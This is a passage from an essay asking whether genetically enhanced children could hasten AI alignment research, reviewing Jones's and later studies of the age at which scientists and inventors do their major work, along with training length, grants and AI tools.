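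He replies mostly in the earlier post, where he argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, because an AI that causes havoc is much easier to make than one that is reliably good for people. He adds that most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, and cleverer ones might see the danger sooner. He also uses a version of what philosophers call the reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. He admits that this isn't a proof, and in the later post he gives a counterargument, that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now and might fail to control people who were very different.

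The little evidence offered is discouraging. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised from 11 million) and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This suggests that making more clever people would not by itself produce many more alignment researchers. It doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference, because few people of any ability are working on the problem.

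In the 2022 model, enhancement could never be worse than doing nothing, even if it sped up AI, because ruin was certain without enhancement. It could be worse if ordinary researchers might succeed alone. Suppose they would solve alignment in year 40, but enhanced people enter research in year 30, contribute nothing to alignment and raise the yearly hazard from 5% to 7%. The chance of solving alignment in time then falls from 12.9% to 10.4%. This loss of 2.5 percentage points is about half the gain that Benson-Tilsen calculated from finishing ten years sooner.

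He wants there to be many enhanced people, so that some will happen to have the wisdom and persistence that nobody knows how to select for. But he also assumes the technology will be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and wrong. Nobody could then ensure that the wise ones worked on alignment, or keep the others from joining AI companies.

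## How the age of major discoveries rose in the twentieth century

If enhanced children have to train as long as other scientists do, past careers give a rough idea of when they would do their major work. In a classic 1953 book, the psychologist Harvey Lehman found that a researcher's output rises steeply through the twenties and thirties, peaks around 40 and then declines slowly. Dean Simonton, another psychologist, later found much the same. Famous physicists have put the peak earlier. Paul Dirac wrote a verse saying that a physicist past thirty would be better off dead. He had made his own great contribution at 26, as had Einstein.

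The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the age at which scientists do their major work rose during the twentieth century, by enough to matter when estimating when genetically enhanced children would do theirs.

### Laureates and inventors

Jones collected the birth dates of all 547 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2003. He added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology, including Leo Baekeland, who made the early plastic Bakelite, and Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine.

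He wanted to know how old people were when they did the work, which for laureates is usually long before the prize. For inventors, he used the year in which the almanac listed the invention. For laureates, he used the Nobel Foundation's biographies, and other reference books where those were unclear, and dated the work of all but three. He found a single year of success in three-quarters of the cases. The remaining prizes seemed to reward several contributions, so he took the middle year of the period. Using the first or last year instead hardly changed the trend.

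The laureates were 38.6 years old on average when they did the work, and the inventors were 39.0. Across both groups, 42% made their great achievement in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Only 7% made it by the age of 26, and nobody did before 19. Ages were spread almost identically in the two groups, although the groups came from separate sources and only 7% of the people belonged to both.

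The average age at which people did their major work rose over the century, by 5.8 years among laureates and 4.9 among inventors. When Jones adjusted for people's fields and countries of birth, the rise was about eight years in both groups. The unadjusted rise was smaller because major work had been shifting towards fields and countries where people tend to do it younger.

The ages at which laureates made their discoveries vary much more than the average has risen. The year of the discovery alone accounts for about 3% of this variation. A rise of six or eight years in the typical age is large, but it is little help in predicting when a particular scientist will do her best work.

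In an early version of the study, Jones (2005) also looked at athletes, whose sports have fixed rules and don't require each generation to learn more than the last. The age at which people broke world records in track and field or won baseball's Most Valuable Player award showed no upward trend. Jones didn't put much weight on this because nobody had set such a record or won the award after 40. A growing number of older people could therefore hardly have affected the average age of the athletes, but could easily have raised that of the scientists.

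### Later starts or more old scientists

The average age at discovery could have risen because there were more older scientists. If a country has more fifty-year-olds than it used to, more of its discoveries will come from them, even if every career runs as before. A later start to the typical career would matter for an enhanced child, but an older workforce would not, because having older colleagues doesn't lengthen her training.

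Jones built a model to separate these effects. The chance that a given discovery came from somebody of age a is:

P(a) = p(a) × x(a) ÷ Σ(p × x)

Here p(a) is the share of the population that is a years old at the time, and x(a) is the "innovation potential" of people that age, or how likely they are to make a great discovery compared with people of other ages. The denominator adds up the same product for every age, so that the chances sum to one. Suppose a country has only 25-year-olds, with a potential of 1, and 50-year-olds, with a potential of 2. If there are equal numbers of each, the 25-year-olds make a third of the discoveries. If the number of 50-year-olds doubles, the 25-year-olds' share falls to a fifth, although neither group's potential has changed.

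Potential is itself the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling:

x(a) = L₁(a) × L₂(a)

L₁(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − μ)/ω))

L₂(a) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − θ)/ρ))

The rising curve, L₁, is the share of future innovators who have finished training and become active by age a. Its midpoint, μ, is the onset age, and ω sets how widely starting ages vary. The falling curve, L₂, is how much potential an active researcher still has at age a. It falls to half at age θ, and a larger ρ makes the decline more gradual. Jones let μ and θ change linearly over the century, then looked for the parameter values that made the discoverers' actual ages most probable.

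This required the age distribution of the population in each decade. He took it from the United States census, so his main estimates use only the 294 innovators born in the United States. He ran the model with the age distributions of the whole population, of people in work, and of scientists and engineers, and all three gave similar answers. The last is the most relevant but the least reliable for the early years, because the 1900 census sample contained only 56 scientists and engineers.

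Jones estimated when people became active in research from the ages at which they made discoveries, without looking up when each person started. The model also assumes that talent is unrelated to length of training. This simplification is convenient but rules out the possibility that the most talented people finish training sooner, which matters most to anyone hoping for early results from enhanced children.

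### What changed and what did not

Jones found that the onset age rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, and that the age of peak potential rose from around 30 to nearly 40. He found no sign of a matching gain later in life.

Putting his estimates for the whole population into the formulas shows where the loss fell. The figures below are percentages of a fully trained researcher's potential before any decline.

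| Age | Potential in 1900 | Potential in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% | 5% |
| 30 | 83% | 29% |
| 35 | 81% | 65% |
| 40 | 68% | 66% |
| 50 | 35% | 35% |

A 25-year-old in 2000 had less than a tenth of the potential of a 25-year-old in 1900, but by age 40 the difference had almost disappeared. On these estimates, potential peaked at about age 31.5 in 1900 and 37.5 in 2000. The peak age rose less than the starting age because people who start later have fewer years before the decline begins.

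Starting ages also vary a good deal around the average. By the same estimates, a tenth of the great innovators of 2000 were active by 26 or 27, and another tenth were not yet active at 37.

These ages favour the longer estimates of how long enhanced children would take. If Jones is right, people capable of major discoveries in 2000 were typically not ready to make one until about age 31, and were most likely to make one six or seven years after that.

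The eight-year rise in onset is much less certain than the rise in the average age. Its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate could be off by chance, is about three years, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from two to fourteen years. When Jones used innovators of all nationalities, 738 people, the onset age rose by just over five years, from 25.8 to about 31. When he allowed the spread of starting ages to change as well, the rise was around six years. The estimated starting age at the end of the century is nearly the same in all these versions. They differ mainly in the starting age for 1900, which matters less for children not yet born.

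The finding about later life is weaker still. Jones required the falling curve to stay above 90% at age 30, so that it would describe only later decline. His main estimates are almost exactly at that limit, which partly explains why he found no movement at all. For inventors alone, where the limit made no difference, the curve moved 4.6 years earlier over the century, with a standard error of twelve years, so the true shift could have been large in either direction. The data contain no evidence that scientists now stay creative for longer, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

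Jones then calculated how much each cause contributed to the eight-year rise in the average age at discovery. With the population's ages held as they were in 1950, the change in potential alone raised the average by about five years, or about 60% of the rise. With potential held at its 1950 level, the ageing population alone raised it by about three years, or about 40%. Most of the ageing effect came in the first two-thirds of the century. In the last third, the baby boomers made the workforce younger for a while.

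By the formulas, a researcher in 1900 could expect the equivalent of about 22 years at full potential over a career, and a researcher in 2000 only about 15. This is the drop of roughly 30% that Jones reports. But the model only compares ages with one another, so the curves would look the same if better instruments and teaching had doubled what scientists of every age could do. The 30% is the loss from starting later if nothing else changed, though other things may well have improved.

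### The evidence that training causes the delay

A delay confined to the start of the career suggests that people were spending longer in training. Jones found the age at which 93% of the laureates received their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate. The average age was 26.5, and it rose by about four years per century, half of the eight-year rise in onset. Training after the doctorate might account for some of the rest, since temporary research posts for new PhDs became longer and more common in the life sciences from the 1960s on.

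Jones's best evidence that longer training contributed to the rise, rather than just coinciding with it, comes from the world wars, which interrupted people's studies for reasons unrelated to their talent. He compared laureates who had finished an undergraduate degree but not a graduate one when war broke out in 1914 or 1939 with laureates who had been at that stage in other years.

Both wars delayed the doctorate by about two years. The 66 people who were between degrees during the Second World War did their great work 2.3 to 2.7 years later than they otherwise would have. They seem to have made up the missing years of training rather than going straight to their discoveries, which suggests that the doctorate was more than a formality. The First World War delayed discoveries by only about four months, but just ten of the future laureates were between degrees during it, too few to tell a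 two-year delay from none. Jones also found that people who lived through either war in their early twenties were less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, after the war had ended.

The wars had almost no effect on the century's overall trend, and Jones doesn't use them to explain it. The wartime interruptions show that a year lost from training is roughly a year lost from the research career. The comparison includes only people who went on to win, so it leaves out anyone who died and anyone who gave up science after four years in the army.

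Within fields, too, the age at doctorate and the age at discovery have tended to rise and fall together. In physics, both fell in the early twentieth century, as quantum mechanics replaced the older theory, and then rose again. Longer lives, or any other cause that affected all scientists equally, would not produce a dip in one field.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones attributes the longer training to the burden of knowledge, meaning that each generation has more to learn before it can do new research. For example, if researchers must understand A, B and C before they can work on problem D, then once D is solved, the next generation must learn A, B, C and D before it can work on E.

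Jones put this in terms of a choice. A researcher wants to maximise her lifetime contribution, which is:

f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, from age E to age T

She trains until age E and dies at age T. The function f(E) is how much her training adds to her work, and g(a) is everything else that affects her output at age a, such as natural ability and health. The best time to stop training is when:

f′(E) × ∫ g(a) da = f(E) × g(E)

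A young scientist deciding how long to train must weigh the benefit of a little more training, which improves her work in all the years she has left, against the work she could be doing now. If the frontier of knowledge moves further away, she can still do little useful research at the age when her teachers were ready, so she does best to keep studying. She then loses some of her early research years, which may be her best if natural ability is highest in youth.

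She could also avoid the longer wait by learning a narrower subject. Jones's example is a chemist who can become expert in making metal alloys, or in both alloys and organic compounds. If D is now the distance to the frontier and b is the breadth of what she studies, her training time is:

E = b × D

Longer training could mean that the frontier of knowledge has moved further away, or only that people are studying more broadly. But if people train for longer and still end up with narrower expertise, the distance to the frontier must have grown, because that distance (D) equals training time (E) divided by breadth (b).

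Jones tested this on ordinary inventors, using American patents from 1975 to 2000. The age at first patent was rising by six years per century, close to the trend among the great innovators. Teams were growing by more than 10% a decade, which suggests that each member was more specialized. Inventors were also becoming less likely to switch to a different area of technology between patents. Jones thought it hard to avoid the conclusion that inventors had to learn more to reach the frontier of knowledge.

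However, the six-year figure is a rate per century, and the average age at first patent rose by only about a year and a half over the 25 years that the patents cover. Age at first patent is also a rough guide to when training ends. According to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*, 22% of first-time filers were over 50, and hardly any of them can have spent thirty years training. They may have changed jobs or had a good idea late. If such people became more common as the workforce aged, the average age at first patent could rise without anybody training for longer.

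Inferring D from E and b also assumes that training time is spent on learning. Suppose a young biologist knows enough to do original work at 29 but spends four more years in temporary posts because there are no permanent ones. Her E rises by four years although the frontier hasn't moved. She may also have specialised because a field with ten times as many people can divide its work more finely. A crowded profession could therefore produce the same combination of longer training and narrower expertise as a growing burden of knowledge.

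Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that if individuals learn more slowly and know a smaller part of their field, they depend more on teams and economic growth suffers. In the earlier study, Jones calculated that the typical American research worker at the end of the century contributed only about a third as much to productivity growth as one in 1900. He based this on a sixfold rise in productivity and a nineteenfold rise in the number of such workers. He attributed nearly half of the decline to shorter careers. That estimate is generous, because a 30% loss from shorter careers would have left the typical worker contributing 70% as much, and something else must have more than halved what remained.

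Research on teams since then gives the idea mixed support. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) tracked the knowledge that papers cite and the histories of the people who wrote them. It describes researchers who specialize and reach other fields through collaborators and varied sources. This is how people would be expected to adapt if nobody could master a whole field any longer.

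*Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners tend to write more disruptive papers, meaning ones that later researchers cite in place of the work that came before. The finding is a correlation, and a disruptive paper is not necessarily a great discovery. Still, it is harder to reconcile with Jones's account, because if people need years of study before they can add anything, teams full of newcomers should rarely change the direction of a field. One possible reason for the pattern is that beginners haven't yet absorbed assumptions that experienced scientists find hard to give up. Beginners may also choose newer topics, where there is less to learn. If so, the burden is real, but people can partly avoid it by choosing their topics carefully.

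### Other reasons for longer training

Jones doubts that longer lives explain much of the increase in time spent studying. Living longer gave people more years to use what they learned, but American boys who had reached the age of ten in 1900 could already expect to live past 60. Few people make great discoveries after that age, so the extra years gave them little reason to study longer.

Jones takes signalling more seriously. Research has become more expensive, and a young scientist may need a long record of training to persuade others to fund her work. The extra years would then build her reputation. Jones replies that prize-winning economists, who rarely need large grants, have also been making their discoveries later. This weakens the explanation based on grants, but economists still have to impress the departments that hire them, and longer training might help with that. Jones allows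 that several causes may contribute.

*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that researchers with PhDs received their first grant as principal investigator from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. This age rose nearly three times as fast as Jones's onset age. Medical knowledge grew a great deal in that time, but it seems unlikely that researchers came to need until 41 to learn enough to run a project. Competition for money and posts is a more natural explanation for most of the increase. Some of those researchers had presumably been doing good work for years on other people's grants, so their first discoveries may have come well before their first NIH grant.

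This disagreement matters for enhanced children. A funder who believed in them could fund them at 24 and waive the usual requirements, which would remove any delay caused by queues and credentials. Any delay caused by the amount there is to learn would remain, and enhanced scientists could shorten it only by learning faster or by knowing less outside their specialty. Jones's evidence suggests that at least some of the delay is of this kind, because the laureates who lost years to the war had to make them up, but it doesn't show how much.

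### Whether prizewinners are a fair sample

The Nobel committee may have come to prefer long and distinguished careers, which would have raised the winners' ages even if science had stayed the same. Jones answers that the almanacs, which just list each year's notable inventions, show nearly the same trend. He adds that such a preference should show up as more discoveries late in life, whereas the change he found was early in life.

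The growth of teams creates a problem that this answer doesn't address. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) examined 683 papers behind the prizes of 432 laureates. The average number of authors per paper tripled, from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016. The number of laureates per paper stayed at about 1.1, so most of the people who now contribute to prize-winning work get no prize for it.

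Suppose a 27-year-old student and her 48-year-old supervisor make a discovery together, and the prize committee honours only the supervisor. Jones's data would record the discovery at age 48, whereas a century earlier the student might have published alone and been recorded at 27. If this happened often enough, the data would show fewer discoveries by young scientists even if they were still making many of them, and the drop would appear at the start of the career, where Jones found it. Almanacs could have the same bias because they name the person responsible for an invention. But this bias can't explain why the laureates themselves finished their doctorates later, so the training evidence is a better guide to the delay than the ages at discovery.

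Nobel Prizes also undercount discoveries made late in a career, because the committees rarely honour a discovery at once and do not choose people who have already died. An economist's chance of winning is highest at 71 or 72, according to *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026), so someone who does her best work at 60 may not live to win. This undercount is another reason to be cautious about Jones's finding that scientists gained nothing in later life.

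### Prizes since 2003

Jones's data on laureates cover prizes up to 2003, and the most recent discovery dates from 1998. The journal article, Jones (2010), reaches the same conclusions. Jones and Bruce Weinberg later extended the data on physics, chemistry and medicine to 2008. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) summarises their findings. Before 1905, about two-thirds of winners had done their prize-winning work before 40, and about a fifth before 30. By 2000, great work before 30 had almost disappeared.

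In *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, Bjørk (2019) studied 178 more recent laureates, starting with the physics and economics prizes of 1995. He averaged each laureate's age over all the papers cited in the scientific background that the Nobel Foundation publishes with each prize, nearly ten per laureate, because he thought that picking one crucial paper for each person was too subjective. The average was 44.1 years, compared with 39.0 in Jones and Weinberg's data for the whole period since 1901.

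Most of that five-year gap seems to be a real difference between recent laureates and earlier ones. Some of it could come from the method, since an average over ten papers includes later work that built on the breakthrough. But when Bjørk compared his ages with Jones and Weinberg's for the same years, he found no statistically significant difference in any of the three sciences. The gap also includes the effect of an ageing population, so 44 is not an estimate of the age at which an individual's potential peaks.

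Bjørk also found that laureates now wait an average of 22 years between the work and the prize, so most of the great discoveries of the 2010s have probably not won yet.

One comparison suggests that the rise may have stopped, at least in medicine. Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor compared the medicine laureates of 1950 to 1982 with those of 1983 to 2015, 154 people in all. Akst reports in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* that the later group were 7.6 years older when they received the prize but had done their prize-winning work at about the same age. Redelmeier and Naylor dated the work using each laureate's five most-cited papers, which may not be the ones that won the prize. If their finding is right, most of the delay in medicine arose before the first group did its work, and extending Jones's straight line to scientists born in the 2030s would overestimate the age at which they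 start.

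## Why some fields reward younger researchers

The Nobel data that Benjamin Jones extended with the economist Bruce Weinberg suggest that the age at which scientists do their major work depends much more on the era they work in than on their field. Choosing physics or mathematics, which have a reputation for early major work, may therefore shorten an enhanced child's wait less than that reputation implies.

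### How the sciences compare

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, dated the prize-winning work of 525 laureates: 182 in physics, 153 in chemistry and 190 in medicine. The table shows their average age when they did it.

| Field | Work up to 1905 | Work from 1985 | Rise in years | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 37.2 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
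| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 | 39.9 |

Over the whole period, average ages differ by at most three years between fields, but the average within each field rose by more than twice that. Physics has the youngest average over the whole period but the oldest since 1985, so its reputation for youth fits an earlier generation. A laureate's field accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in age, and changes over time within the fields account for about 12%. Most of the rest comes from differences between individuals. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, a separate collection, gives similar whole-period averages of 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine.

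The recent averages of 45 to 50 are well above the peak age of nearly 40 that Jones found in his earlier study. One reason is that the workforce has aged, which raises the average but not the peak. Potential also falls more slowly after the peak than it rises before it, so late discoveries pull the average up. If there were equal numbers of people at every age, Jones's curves for 2000 would give an average of about 42.

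The samples also differ. Jones's estimates drew on the whole century and on inventors as well as laureates, while the recent averages cover only work done since 1985 that had won a prize by 2008. So few people in each field qualify that the true average for physics could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 57. The peak age is a better guide than the average to when an enhanced child might do major work.

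### When physicists did their best work young

In physics, unlike the other two sciences, the age at which scientists did their major work fell before it rose. The share of prize-winning work done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share done by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. By 2000, the share done by 40 had fallen to 19%. Jones and Weinberg fitted smooth curves to a small number of prizes, so the dates are approximate, and the 1923 peak could be anywhere between 1905 and 1942. But they found the same pattern in sources other than the Nobel Prize.

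In these years, physicists developed quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave on the scale of atoms. Werner Heisenberg produced his version, matrix mechanics, in 1925, when he was 23, and his uncertainty principle two years later. Other leading physicists of the time were similarly young. Wolfgang Pauli did his prize-winning work at 25, and Dirac did his at 26.

At 21, Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism, the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, magnetism and light. Within four years he had made both of his great discoveries, so he can't have needed much of what the examiners wanted him to know. Older physicists had spent years mastering knowledge that had suddenly become less useful.

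Jones and Weinberg looked for signs of this in what physicists cited. For every year of the century, they measured the age of the references in each field's 100 most-cited papers and compared it with the rest of science. Physics references were most recent, relative to other fields, in about 1935. Individual physicists also turned to newer work during their careers, so the arrival of young people with new reading lists doesn't fully explain the shift. In the Kellogg School of Management's summary, Weinberg says the pattern suggests that "older scientists didn't have any advantage".

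Even in 1923, when the share of prize-winning work done by young physicists peaked, physicists did more than two-thirds of their prize-winning work after 30. Genetically enhanced researchers who entered a field this open to the young might do their best work several years sooner, but they would probably still do most of it in their thirties.

### What goes with early work

Two facts about a laureate helped to predict the age at which the work came: whether it was theoretical, and how old the laureate was on receiving a final degree, nearly always a doctorate. Jones and Weinberg's estimate was:

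age at prize-winning work ≈ 31.9 + 0.304 × age at final degree − 4.4 if the work was theoretical

A theorist who finished a doctorate at 25 would be expected to do their major work at about 35, and an experimenter who finished at 30 at about 41. Allowing for chance, theorists could do their major work about two and a half to six years earlier than experimenters who finished at the same age, and each extra year before the doctorate could go with a delay of 0.1 to 0.5 years.

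Both figures are associations whose causes Jones and Weinberg did not identify. People who finish a doctorate early may be quicker at everything. Upheaval in a field may both attract theorists and let newcomers of every kind contribute sooner. In physics, the age at major work fell and then rose among theorists and experimenters considered separately, so the growth of theory can explain only part of the change.

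The data also include only winners, so they show that successful theorists made their discoveries earlier, but not whether a 25-year-old who chose theory would be more or less likely to discover anything important. If the open problems in her field needed experiments, choosing theory to save four years would be a mistake.

### Mathematics

Both predictors suggest that mathematicians should do their major work young. Mathematics is entirely theoretical, and mathematicians finish their doctorates younger than most scientists. In the United States in 2024, their median age at completion was 29.3, and only 1.5% were 25 or younger, according to *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the government's science statistics centre. But physical scientists finish at the same median age, and great work in physics and chemistry now comes late.

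Old knowledge also seems to keep its value in mathematics. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) measured the age of the references in about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. The only branch of mathematics it covered was the study of partial differential equations, where the average reference was 14.9 years old in 2013 and 17.2 in 2022, the oldest of any field in the data. In particle physics the average rose from 10.3 to 13.7. If Jones and Weinberg are right about what recent references indicate, both fields are moving away from the conditions of the 1920s.

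The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes only to people under 40, so it is poor evidence of the age at which mathematicians do their best work. Mathematicians seldom need a laboratory, so an enhanced child who was ready early could start research without waiting to be given one.

### Machine learning

AI papers have been citing more recent work. Nguyen and Eger found that between 2013 and 2022, the average age of references fell from 10.9 years to 7.6 in machine learning and to about 6.2 in natural language processing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar decline from 2018 to 2022 in industry-funded AI papers.

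Rapid growth could also explain these figures, which resemble those for physics in the 1920s. The number of machine-learning papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about twentyfold in nine years. If the field had always grown at that rate, and researchers picked their references at random from everything it had published, the average reference would be only three years old, because most papers would be new. The average age could therefore have fallen without any old knowledge losing its value. Jones and Weinberg's comparison with other sciences accounts for growth that all of science shared, but not for growth in physics alone.

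Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. In 2012 a system called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. It used deep learning, a method that trains networks with many layers of simple connected units, which most of the field had thought impractical. By then the researchers in the study had been publishing for more than a decade on average, mostly on other methods.

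Bao and colleagues scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones. Before deep learning took over, the score had no clear connection with how many citations the new papers received. Afterwards, researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more but had less influence, and those who had been most successful before were slower to change. Bao and colleagues conclude that the shift devalued the expertise that had given established researchers their advantage.

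The effect was modest. A score 10 points higher went with a fall of about two places in a ranking of 100 papers. Bao and colleagues also didn't record the ages of the people who made the breakthroughs. An opening for people of low standing doesn't necessarily favor the young, since a 45-year-old from another field could use it too.

People have done well-known AI work at a wide range of ages. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students when they created AlexNet with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, who was in his sixties. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for earlier work on neural networks, which Hopfield had published at 48 and Hinton at 37. That year's chemistry prize went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They were 44 and about 35 when its second version succeeded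 in 2020. The four laureates' average age at the time of this work was 41, about the same as for laureates in general, but four people are too few to reveal a pattern.

The Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, is weaker evidence of when researchers do their major work because it comes so late. *Turing Award elites revisited* (2021) gives a median age of 57 at the award, which sometimes follows the work by two decades. The youngest winner was Donald Knuth, at 36.

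Newcomers write many of the papers in language-processing research. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that 45% of the people who published in the field's main archive in 2018 had never published there before, and that at least half were in their first or second year of publishing there. Some would have been experienced researchers from other fields. Any field that grows this fast will have many newcomers, even if they don't do its most important work.

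### Whether alignment is like physics in 1925

Alignment research is too young for Jones and Weinberg's method, which relies on decades of hindsight about which discoveries mattered. Citations offer indirect evidence, and the closest data cover reward models, which developers can use in training to score an AI system's answers by how well they match what people want. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward-model papers published in 2025 cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, and that 62% of their references were less than two years old. A newcomer who had read the previous four years of literature would know most of what these papers drew on.

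However, the same paper treats the recent references partly as a sign of neglect. Researchers on reward models seldom cite older work on measuring the quality of computer-written text, though it deals with some of the same problems. Heisenberg could ignore much of classical electromagnetism because he didn't need it. If researchers overlook knowledge they do need, their field may be easy to enter, but newcomers will waste time rediscovering that knowledge.

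Machine learning may also be getting harder to enter. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, have become harder to read. Readability formulas mostly count things like word and sentence length, so this is weak evidence that the ideas are harder too. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the references in machine-learning papers had stopped getting younger by 2022. Benson-Tilsen thinks newcomers must first understand why many earlier ideas failed.

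Alignment today seems closer to physics in 1925 than in 2000, at least in how little old literature its researchers use. But young physicists in 1925 could immediately check a new theory against decades of precise measurements of the light that atoms give off. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the most important alignment problems will appear only in AI systems that nobody has built yet, young alignment researchers have no comparable way to test their theories.

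The larger difficulty for enhanced children is that the field may have changed by the time they enter it, decades from now. A child born in 2032 would be 25 in 2057, as far from the present as the mid-1950s were from Heisenberg's discovery. By the mid-1950s, the share of great physics done by people under 40 had been falling for about twenty years, because students had to learn the new theory as well. If alignment research makes progress, young researchers' share of its major work may fall for the same reason. If it makes none, the field might stay easy to enter, or a new kind of AI might make the old work obsolete, as deep learning did in 2012. Nobody can plan a child's career around such an upheaval, although a child already studying AI when it came would be well placed.

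### Shorter doctorates

American computer scientists finish their doctorates at a median age of 30.8, later than mathematicians or physicists. In Jones and Weinberg's formula, finishing at 25 instead, as an enhanced child might, is associated with doing major work only 1.8 years earlier. Jones's evidence from the Second World War suggests a bigger gain, since students whose doctorates were delayed about two years by the war made their discoveries at least two years late. If finishing a doctorate one year earlier brought major work forward by a full year, finishing at 25 would bring it forward by nearly six years.

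But those students still got their training, just later. A shorter doctorate removes some of the training, and a student who needed it would have to make it up afterwards. Shortening the doctorate therefore saves only the years in which she would have learned little of use, and neither study measured how many years that is.

Some of the years before a doctorate might be easy to save. In NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate*, computer scientists take 8.2 years to get from a first degree to a doctorate but spend only 5.6 years in the doctoral programme. They presumably spend much of the difference on jobs, breaks and earlier courses. An enhanced child who wanted to start research early could skip most of these, although a few years at an AI company might teach her more than a few years at a university.

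American scientists and engineers took 9.3 years to get from their first degree to a doctorate in 1994, but only 8.0 in 2024. This doesn't fit easily with a growing burden of knowledge, unless they now do more of their learning after the doctorate.

### Earlier grants

Biomedical researchers now also finish their doctorates about a year sooner than in 1994, but they wait longer to run their own projects. The typical age at a first major grant as principal investigator from NIH, the medical research funder, rose from 38 in 1995 to 42 in 2025 (NIH, 2026). The rise has stopped for now. *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (NIH, 2026) reports a median of 42 or 43 in every year from 2021 to 2025. Researchers with PhDs have a median of 41, more than ten years after the typical biologist receives a doctorate.

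NIH already makes some awards to people much earlier in their careers. The youngest group, recipients of the DP5 award, had a median age of 34 in 2025 and made up 12 of the 1,735 people who received a first major grant that year. Enhanced children would need awards like this to become normal and to go to people about ten years younger.

Funding more new researchers doesn't necessarily mean funding younger ones. In October 2026 NIH announced that it had funded 1,648 "early-stage" investigators in a year, a record and 25% above the ten-year average. But the median age of early-stage investigators was 40 in both 2024 and 2025 (NIH 2026, published in February), so the increase mainly helps people who are already close to the peak age.

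Grant rules matter less for alignment research because companies and charities fund it as well as governments. A donor could hire a gifted 20-year-old immediately. The delay caused by grant rules is therefore the easiest part to remove, but it is also shorter in alignment than in medicine.

### Help from AI

AI could shorten training by teaching people faster, or by doing tasks they would otherwise have to learn. The best large-scale evidence is about AI doing such tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and followed more than two million people from the start of their research careers. Those who used AI in their research first led a project after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

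Again, this is an association, and ambitious students, or those in well-equipped laboratories, may be more likely to adopt new tools and would have got ahead anyway. Leading a project is also much easier than making a major discovery. The data run to 2025 but mostly cover older statistical software and image-recognition systems, not the chatbots and agents researchers use now. Current tools might save much more than 1.4 years, or they might let students publish sooner with less understanding.

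AI could make it harder to start a research career. In the same data, research teams that used AI had an average of two junior members, while other teams had nearly three. If AI takes over tasks that laboratories used to give students, there may be fewer training places. Enhanced children might easily get the remaining places, but they would have fewer people their own age to work with. AI-assisted research also covered a slightly narrower range of topics and clustered in areas with plentiful data, where a breakthrough like quantum mechanics seems unlikely.

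It is too early to know whether AI tutoring helps people make major discoveries younger. Chatbots good enough to teach science are only a few years old, so nobody who has learned from one since childhood could have finished a normal education yet. A trial could show that pupils learn algebra faster with an AI tutor, but not whether they will reach the frontier of a field at 22 instead of 31. Doctoral students may learn some things, such as which problems are worth years of effort, only by trying and failing.

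Children born in the 2030s would have better AI tutors than children have today. But an AI that could bring a teenager to the frontier of alignment research would need about as much expertise as the field's researchers, and by then it might be doing much of the research itself.

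## Whether abler people do important work sooner

Some people think enhanced children could do important work before their thirties, because very able people have done original work much younger than that. Carl Friedrich Gauss was 18 when he proved that a ruler and compass are enough to draw a regular 17-sided polygon, the first new result of its kind since the ancient Greeks. Évariste Galois founded a branch of algebra before he died at 20. Lawrence Bragg was 22 when he worked out how to find the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics at 25.

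On this view, much of the usual wait before doing important work is due to custom. The idea that teenagers are too young for serious work is fairly recent, and many of the rules that keep them in school have little to do with what the cleverest could achieve. A child who can learn a year's mathematics in three months usually has to spend the full year on it. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found in 2013 that mathematically gifted American children who skipped a grade published their first scientific papers earlier than similar children who did not.

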